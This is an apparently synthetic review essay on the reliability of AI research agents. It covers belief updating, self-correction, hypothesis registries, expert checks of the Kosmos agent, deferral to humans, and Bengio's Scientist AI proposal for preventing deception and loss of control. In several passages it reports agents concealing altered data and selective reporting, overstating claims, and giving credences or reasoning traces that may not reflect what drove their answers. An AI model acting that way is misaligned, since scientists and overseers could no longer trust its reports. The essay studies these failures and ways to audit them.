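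In the first laboratory to join, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. Times Higher Education quotes one that posted an "important correction to my own headline" because it judged the news urgent. Another agent checked its work after an editor agent warned about flaws in other submissions. It found that answers had leaked into its test and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

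The agents had less reason than most human scientists to defend a failed hypothesis, because the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The corrections show that agents can withdraw claims in public, but we can't tell from them how often agents missed an error, because nobody knows how many of the other 42 agents in that laboratory also had something to correct.

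Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints on matching subjects, without being told which were which. On a 10-point scale, they rated the agents' papers 2.08 points higher for "claim calibration" and 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour, but slightly lower for novelty and significance. Claim calibration here means how well a paper's conclusions match the evidence it presents, not how accurate its stated probabilities are.

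Other results cast doubt on these ratings. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect, although a weak test can easily miss a real effect. The Gemini models also judged only the text, and Maier reports that all 21 text-only judges in the study failed a basic check that used scrambled text.

Reviewers who read only the text were just as unreliable in a journal that one laboratory set up for its agents. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The objection therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of a paper. Running code was far more informative. When a guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data, the main conclusion no longer held for 77 of the 156 major criticisms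 and 24 of the 120 minor ones.

The researchers concluded that interaction among agents "was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour", Times Higher Education reports. Agents that relied on manuscripts alone missed errors in the code. The study covered only computational research, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026).

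### Why models overreact to some results and ignore others

In the EDB-Bio test, models asked for a probability changed it by more than a single result justified. Agents in long runs often leave results unused. Both findings can be true because the first is about the size of an update and the second is about whether the agent updates at all. An agent could overreact to one result and skip the next three, but none of these studies measured both behaviours in the same runs.

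The agents that worked on the two unpublished AI papers proposed research directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then quickly rejected those directions based on poor or artificial data. Later they kept to unpromising directions through round after round of negative reviews. Long runs can therefore include both errors, dropping promising directions too soon and keeping unpromising ones too long.

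The models also have to produce different outputs. In EDB-Bio, a model receives one new result and must immediately give a probability. An agent in a simple loop of reasoning and acting doesn't have to give one and can go straight to its next action. Zhang and Li asked their agents at the end of each run whether the data supported the answer. The agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs that followed the reversal, compared with 13% of the runs that kept the original answer. Their reports thus reflected the contrary evidence even when they hadn't changed their answers.

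Prior knowledge explains part of the difference too. Few models would start with a firm belief about the narrow claims in EDB-Bio, but the agents in Zhang and Li's test could answer most of the questions before they opened the data. A contrary result that would reverse a 50/50 guess may barely lower a firm belief, so a model could overreact to it and still give the same answer.

These studies did not test whether one error causes the other. An agent that overreacts to its first result might become too confident to see any value in later ones, which would fit the calculation of expected information gain. The studies also didn't vary the length of a run while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether agents lose track of evidence as their records grow.

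### Better training or better scaffolds?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that scaffolds alone can't repair these failures and that developers should train models to reason better. Their main evidence is a statistical model that predicts whether a run succeeds. Reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions for each base model and domain, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The domain and difficulty of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

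The share of variance that a factor explains depends on which options the researchers compared. If a laboratory grew many yeast strains at 29 °C and 30 °C, temperature would explain almost none of the differences in growth, even though 60 °C would kill every strain. The two scaffolds in the trace study were also close to each other. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls as a single text. In the other, it calls tools through a structured interface. Neither was designed to store hypotheses or to make the agent reconsider them after each result.

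The 1.5% also refers to task success, not changes of mind. The researchers labelled the reasoning only in ReAct traces, which contain explicit reasoning steps, so the percentages for ignored evidence and missing updates can't show whether the other scaffold did better or worse.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested what they call an extreme form of scaffolding, in which agents started partway through a task with the first steps of an earlier successful run already in the record. One or two such steps were enough to improve the results in workflows, but only a nearly complete run helped in the ion, molecule and synthesis tasks. This is good evidence that examples of sound work don't teach an agent to continue in the same way. But giving an agent a few good steps is different from requiring it to mark every result as supporting or conflicting, as EpiCompass does.

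Scaffolds that keep such records have raised scores. EpiCompass increased the share of correct laws on NewtonBench by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the base model. Across the six success rates (three base models, each with and without the scaffold), the base model accounts for about 72% of the variation and the scaffold for 25%, a ratio of about three to one. In the trace study, by contrast, reasoning ability explained 28 times as much variation as the scaffold. The comparison is rough, because the trace study also included differences between tasks.

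The two results therefore don't conflict. Swapping one general-purpose scaffold for another makes little difference, while adding a record of beliefs can make a moderate one. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) supports the first claim. When the base model stayed the same, AI reviews of the manuscripts showed no consistent differences between scaffolds, although manuscripts from newer models tended to do better. In Zhang and Li's test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed reversed evidence in 67% of runs with the biology scaffold, Biomni, and 52% with the general one, but Biomni had only 18 runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

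The 936-agent study also provides weak evidence that procedure matters. The agents' overall advantage over human preprints came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. However, the laboratories chose their own models and topics, so those choices may also have contributed to the difference.

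Training can also help, at least with the size of updates, as it did for Ibis0 in the fields it was trained on. General progress in models has improved some behaviours too, with Claude Opus 5 satisfying 59.5% of the integrity items in *Into the Unknown* and Claude Opus 5.5 satisfying 90.4%. But Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence less often than the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not necessarily more responsive to evidence.

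Zhang and Li found that when the data were reversed, nearly nine times out of ten the benchmark's own score ranked a run that followed the data below one that ignored them. Language models acting as judges, with the same answer key, did no better. Training on such scores with imperfect data would reward agents for recalling the expected answer.

Rewarding good-looking reasoning traces has a different weakness, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. An agent could learn to write that it had updated its belief and then give the same answer as before. Altered datasets would be harder to exploit this way, since the agent would have to change its answer when the data no longer support it. Hiding familiar names would make it even harder to pass the test from memory.

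## How can human scientists check an agent's beliefs and decide when to rely on them?

Suppose an agent reports a credence of 0.9 that a compound protects yeast from acid. A biologist can check the claim by repeating the growth test. She can also read the agent's log to see which results it gives as reasons for that credence. It is harder to check whether those results actually led to the credence, because the agent may have recalled the answer from its training and written the reasons afterwards.

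A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. A lucky guess may be true even though the agent recorded no reasons for it, and a carefully recorded experiment can lead to a false claim if the acid was weak. An agent can also support a correct answer with a sound argument that it didn't use to reach that answer. This becomes harmful when the agent recalls a wrong answer and writes an argument for it that seems equally good.

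### A permanent log for every hypothesis

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, by Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi, describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), a hypothesis registry designed to make an agent's reasoning traceable. Each hypothesis has an identifier, a statement, a testable prediction, a credence and a log. The registry adds entries to the log but never deletes or overwrites them. It also links each entry to the one before with a code computed from the contents, so later tampering can be detected. However, the agent can still write a false entry.

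To change a credence, the agent must attach a piece of evidence, mark it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and state a new credence with a reason. For computations and analyses, it must also certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Without this certification, the registry keeps the result but leaves the credence unchanged. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its credence is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2. It can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further.

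In the published example, the agent gave one hypothesis an initial credence of 0.35. It then attached a piece of evidence, lowered the credence to 0.16 and declared the hypothesis refuted. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times more likely if the hypothesis was false than if it was true. A reader can look up the evidence and judge whether that factor is reasonable. "Refuted" can also be a weak verdict, because if the agent's credences are calibrated, about one in six hypotheses it declares refuted at a credence of 0.16 are true.

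Takahara and Mizoguchi tested HEP on three questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours, and why. The resulting rules describe that model, and nobody has yet checked how well they match real materials. The researchers also compared HEP with the planning agent mentioned earlier, which never updated its beliefs. Both agents used GPT-5.5, with three runs each. When HEP gathered evidence, its next step was a belief update 78% of the time.

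This difference is partly a result of how the comparison was set up. HEP gives the agent a tool for updating credences, and the researchers counted a belief update whenever a call to that tool changed a credence. The planning agent had no such tool. The comparison shows that an agent will keep a record of its beliefs if the scaffold requires it, but not that its conclusions are more accurate.

### Who judges the evidence?

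Every hypothesis that started with a credence above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high credences only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. If ten hypotheses each start with a calibrated credence of 0.8, the chance that all ten are true is 11%, and for twenty it is about 1%. A long run of supported hypotheses with no failures would therefore suggest that the agent's starting credences were too low or its tests too easy.

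Hypotheses that the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for new ones. A typical merged hypothesis met the threshold for support before the agent had tested it. The high starting point can be justified, because evidence supported the earlier hypotheses. But a reader should check that the agent didn't count the same evidence twice by attaching it again after the merger.

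The agent also certifies its own evidence, so it could accept weak results that favour its hypothesis and find fault with results that contradict it. Because the registry keeps rejected results, a reader can check for this bias. If an agent had rejected two of 20 supporting results and ten of 20 contrary ones, somebody should examine the ten. The registry doesn't show results that the agent never attached. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses, ran computations and attached none of the results.

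Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing the agent's judgement with automatic checks where possible, or having an independent agent review the evidence. In the yeast laboratory, a program could reject any growth result from a plate whose control wells had failed. Researchers could also plant a plausible but false hypothesis with a confidence of 0.85 and see whether the agent's tests lower that confidence.

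### What experts found when they checked Kosmos

Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, analyses datasets and searches the literature for up to 12 hours at a time. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists did their own analyses or literature searches without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The table's counts are the only ones that fit the published percentages.

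| Basis of the statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All statements | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

The sample included only 19 synthesis statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. These are also the statements a scientist most wants to rely on, because they interpret the results. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value, and their evaluators noted that it makes overly strong claims.

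Kosmos links each statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it. In a study of type 2 diabetes, for example, it proposed that a DNA variant makes a regulatory protein called ATF3 bind more strongly, based partly on a p-value of 0.042. A reader who saw only that p-value would not know that the analysis had searched several databases for 12 candidate proteins and that ATF3 gave the only significant match. If there were no real effects and Kosmos had run 12 independent tests without a correction, it would have had a 46% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05.

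A link to the code is less useful when the problem is in the interpretation. Kosmos concluded that the brains of cooled mice were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones, because it found no strong correlation between the new products and their raw materials. The code for that analysis could be perfect, but the dataset contained only the amount of each substance present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that settling the question would require measuring how fast the cells make each substance.

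Following every link is also a lot of work. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. An average report has three or four findings with about 25 claims each, so at 79.4% accuracy it would contain about 15 to 21 false claims. Journals could share the work by auditing agents' logs and code, as Nihar Shah proposes in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. His team found that AI systems did not disclose altered data and selective reporting in their papers.

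Reproducing an analysis on the same data can't reveal a flaw in the data. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent's hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, on a separate group of patients and included a randomised control. Randomised data contain no real effects, so any discovery an agent makes in them is a false alarm. A laboratory can use such a control to estimate the agent's false alarm rate without having an expert read every claim.

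### When should an agent ask a person?

An agent can save experts' time by acting alone when it is confident and asking a person when it isn't, which is known as *deferral*. Suppose a laboratory loses £1,000 if it acts on a false finding or rejects a true one, and an expert who never makes mistakes charges £100 to check a finding. An agent with a credence *p* in its finding expects to lose £1,000 × (1 − p) by acting without a check, so it should ask the expert if *p* is below 0.9. If the expert is right only 95% of the time, a check saves £1,000 × (0.95 − p) on average before the fee, and the agent should ask only if *p* is below 0.85.

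This rule needs credences that are calibrated and that discriminate between true and false findings. An agent that reports 0.95 but is right 70% of the time would skip a £100 check that, even with the fallible expert, saves £250 on average. An agent that gives every finding 0.8 would ask for a check on every one, so the rule would save no time.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, trained a small Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) to make research decisions, such as whether the evidence is sufficient, what to do next and whether an advisor should review the work. The model reads a project summary and assigns a probability to each option. The researchers then used conformal prediction to turn these probabilities into sets of options meant to include the right one 95% of the time.

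On 500 test cases, the sets contained 1.5 options on average and included the right one 97.1% of the time. A version of the model trained without the project summary needed 3.6 options for similar coverage. An agent could go ahead when the set contains a single option, and show a scientist both options when it contains "continue" and "abandon".

However, rules generated both the cases and the right answers, so the 97.1% measures agreement with those rules. In an earlier version of the benchmark, another language model judged 60 cases without seeing the rules' answers and agreed with only 15 of them, about as many as expected by chance. This may be because that model was bad at research decisions, but the rules may also be a poor guide to them. The trained model was right in every test case about whether an advisor should review the work, so it had learned the rule, but this doesn't show whether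 a scientist would have wanted to be asked.

The researchers also used the earlier version to measure how well a larger model's confidence separated its right choices from its wrong ones. The AUROC for choosing the next action was 0.542, barely better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues describe a way to pass low-confidence decisions to a stronger model or a person, but they have not tested whether it improves research.

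### How people read an agent's confidence

Deferring to a person works only if that person can judge the answer better than the agent can. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people recruited online to read a language model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The models' own token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75–0.78, compared with 0.59–0.60 for the readers' estimates. The models' fluent explanations hid uncertainty that their token probabilities contained. The models tested were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old.

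In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of different lengths. Readers adjusted their confidence to the wording, as they should. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with only a statement of confidence).

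Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers showed better calibration and discrimination in those cases but answered no more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most readers had little specialist knowledge, so even when they rightly doubted the model's answer, they had no better one. A scientist who doubts an agent's finding can at least run another test.

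*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. Groups of 25 people with a high-school education saw hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often they accepted right and wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

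| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments for and against the answer. The trace helped people accept right answers, while the two arguments helped them reject wrong ones. These figures do not clearly support the paper's conclusion that only the two arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If acting on a false finding is a worse mistake than rejecting a true one, a laboratory should prefer the two arguments. But the groups were so small that several of these differences could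 be due to chance.

References to evidence also seem to help people decide when to rely on an AI's answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between people's own answers and the AI's by 12%. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

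Specialists working in their own field may do better than these participants. But a report like those from Kosmos can combine genetics, statistics and cell biology, and few readers are experts in all three. A laboratory could test its own scientists by recording how likely they think each claim is to be true, before and after they read the agent's explanation, and comparing both estimates with later results.

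### Does the agent act on the belief it reports?

An agent's reported credence may differ from the one it uses, which is a separate problem from the poor calibration discussed so far. For example, an agent might report 0.9 because its users like definite findings, but plan its experiments as if the question were still open.

Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal the difference. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that a model can reach correct answers even when its reasoning trace is meaningless to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries rather than the traces themselves.

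A laboratory can test an agent by changing something that should not affect its belief. For example, it could give the agent identical growth data twice, once with a note saying the laboratory hopes the compound works and once with a note saying it hopes the compound fails. The agent should report the same credence both times. The comparison shows whether the laboratory's hopes influence the reported credence, even if the agent's written explanation doesn't mention them.

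An agent's choices are also evidence about its beliefs. In the earlier example, Test A had an expected information gain of 0.53 bits at a credence of 0.5, but only 0.21 bits at 0.9. Suppose another test uses the same resources and has an expected gain of 0.3 bits about an equally important question. An agent that reports 0.9 should prefer the other test. If it keeps choosing Test A, it may be less sure than it claims. But language models are bad at choosing informative experiments, so a single odd choice is weak evidence of insincerity.

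With a registry, researchers can test whether the stored credence affects the agent's decisions. They could copy the project, change the credence in a hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.3, and let the agent continue. If it then plans the same experiments and gives the same advice, the stored number probably isn't affecting its decisions, though the log could still be complete and the hypothesis true.

### Separating the predictor from the agent

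In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a more radical solution called Scientist AI. One system would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own, and separate parts would take any actions. The researchers mainly wanted to prevent AI systems from deceiving people or escaping human control. But the proposal also applies to scientific agents, because a system without goals would have no incentive to exaggerate its confidence in a finding.

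Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail. It has three main parts:

- **Preparing the data.** A program separates reports from facts. "A paper states that the compound protects yeast" is a fact about the paper, which the system can accept even if the compound does nothing. "The compound protects yeast" is a hypothesis whose probability the system has to estimate.
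- **Training the predictor.** The predictor learns to estimate how probable each statement is, given a fixed dataset. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers.
- **Using the predictions.** Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to ask and what to do. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

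In a laboratory, the separate code could choose experiments by expected information gain, much as the Twenty Questions program did. The predictor would not be rewarded for sounding sure, whereas an ordinary language model could learn to sound sure because it is trained partly on people's approval of its answers.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They consider harms that would require many false answers that fit together. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that

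P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. In an invented example, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because few possible predictors would make the combination of errors needed to be dangerous and nothing in the training rewards those errors. Experiments are needed to measure how small they are in a real system.

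The argument is not enough for a laboratory to rely on a credence of 0.9. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on its data, prior assumptions and computing power, not on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor, and the proof does not cover isolated mistakes. Its credences would need the same calibration tests as any other model's.

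The predictor's answers could also differ from what it has learned internally, a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. The design has the predictor reason through explicit written statements, each with its own probability, and penalises contradictions among them. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, since some of what a network has learned may be impossible to express in such statements. They argue that their safety bound still holds, because serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of errors. Even without such a pattern, the predictor could mislead a biologist by omitting one relevant fact about a compound.

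Another assumption is that the predictor will learn to treat "the compound protects yeast" as a claim about the world in fields where its training data are almost all reports. If it doesn't, it may estimate how likely scientists are to make the claim instead of how likely the claim is to be true. The two estimates would differ most for popular but mistaken beliefs, where an independent judgement would be most useful.

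Scientists also need to check the part of the system that acts, even when it is separate from the predictor. Suppose the code queries the predictor about 100 hypotheses and reports only the five with the highest probabilities. Each probability could be an honest estimate, but a reader would not know about the other 95. The proof doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor or people who misuse it. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". Some critics also doubt that Scientist AI can catch up with the leading systems in time to matter.

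The work is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. It also describes agents built on the predictor as a current research direction. Until such a predictor exists, a laboratory can use part of the idea by having a second model, which gets no credit for discoveries, estimate the probability of each claim from the raw results before it sees the agent's report.
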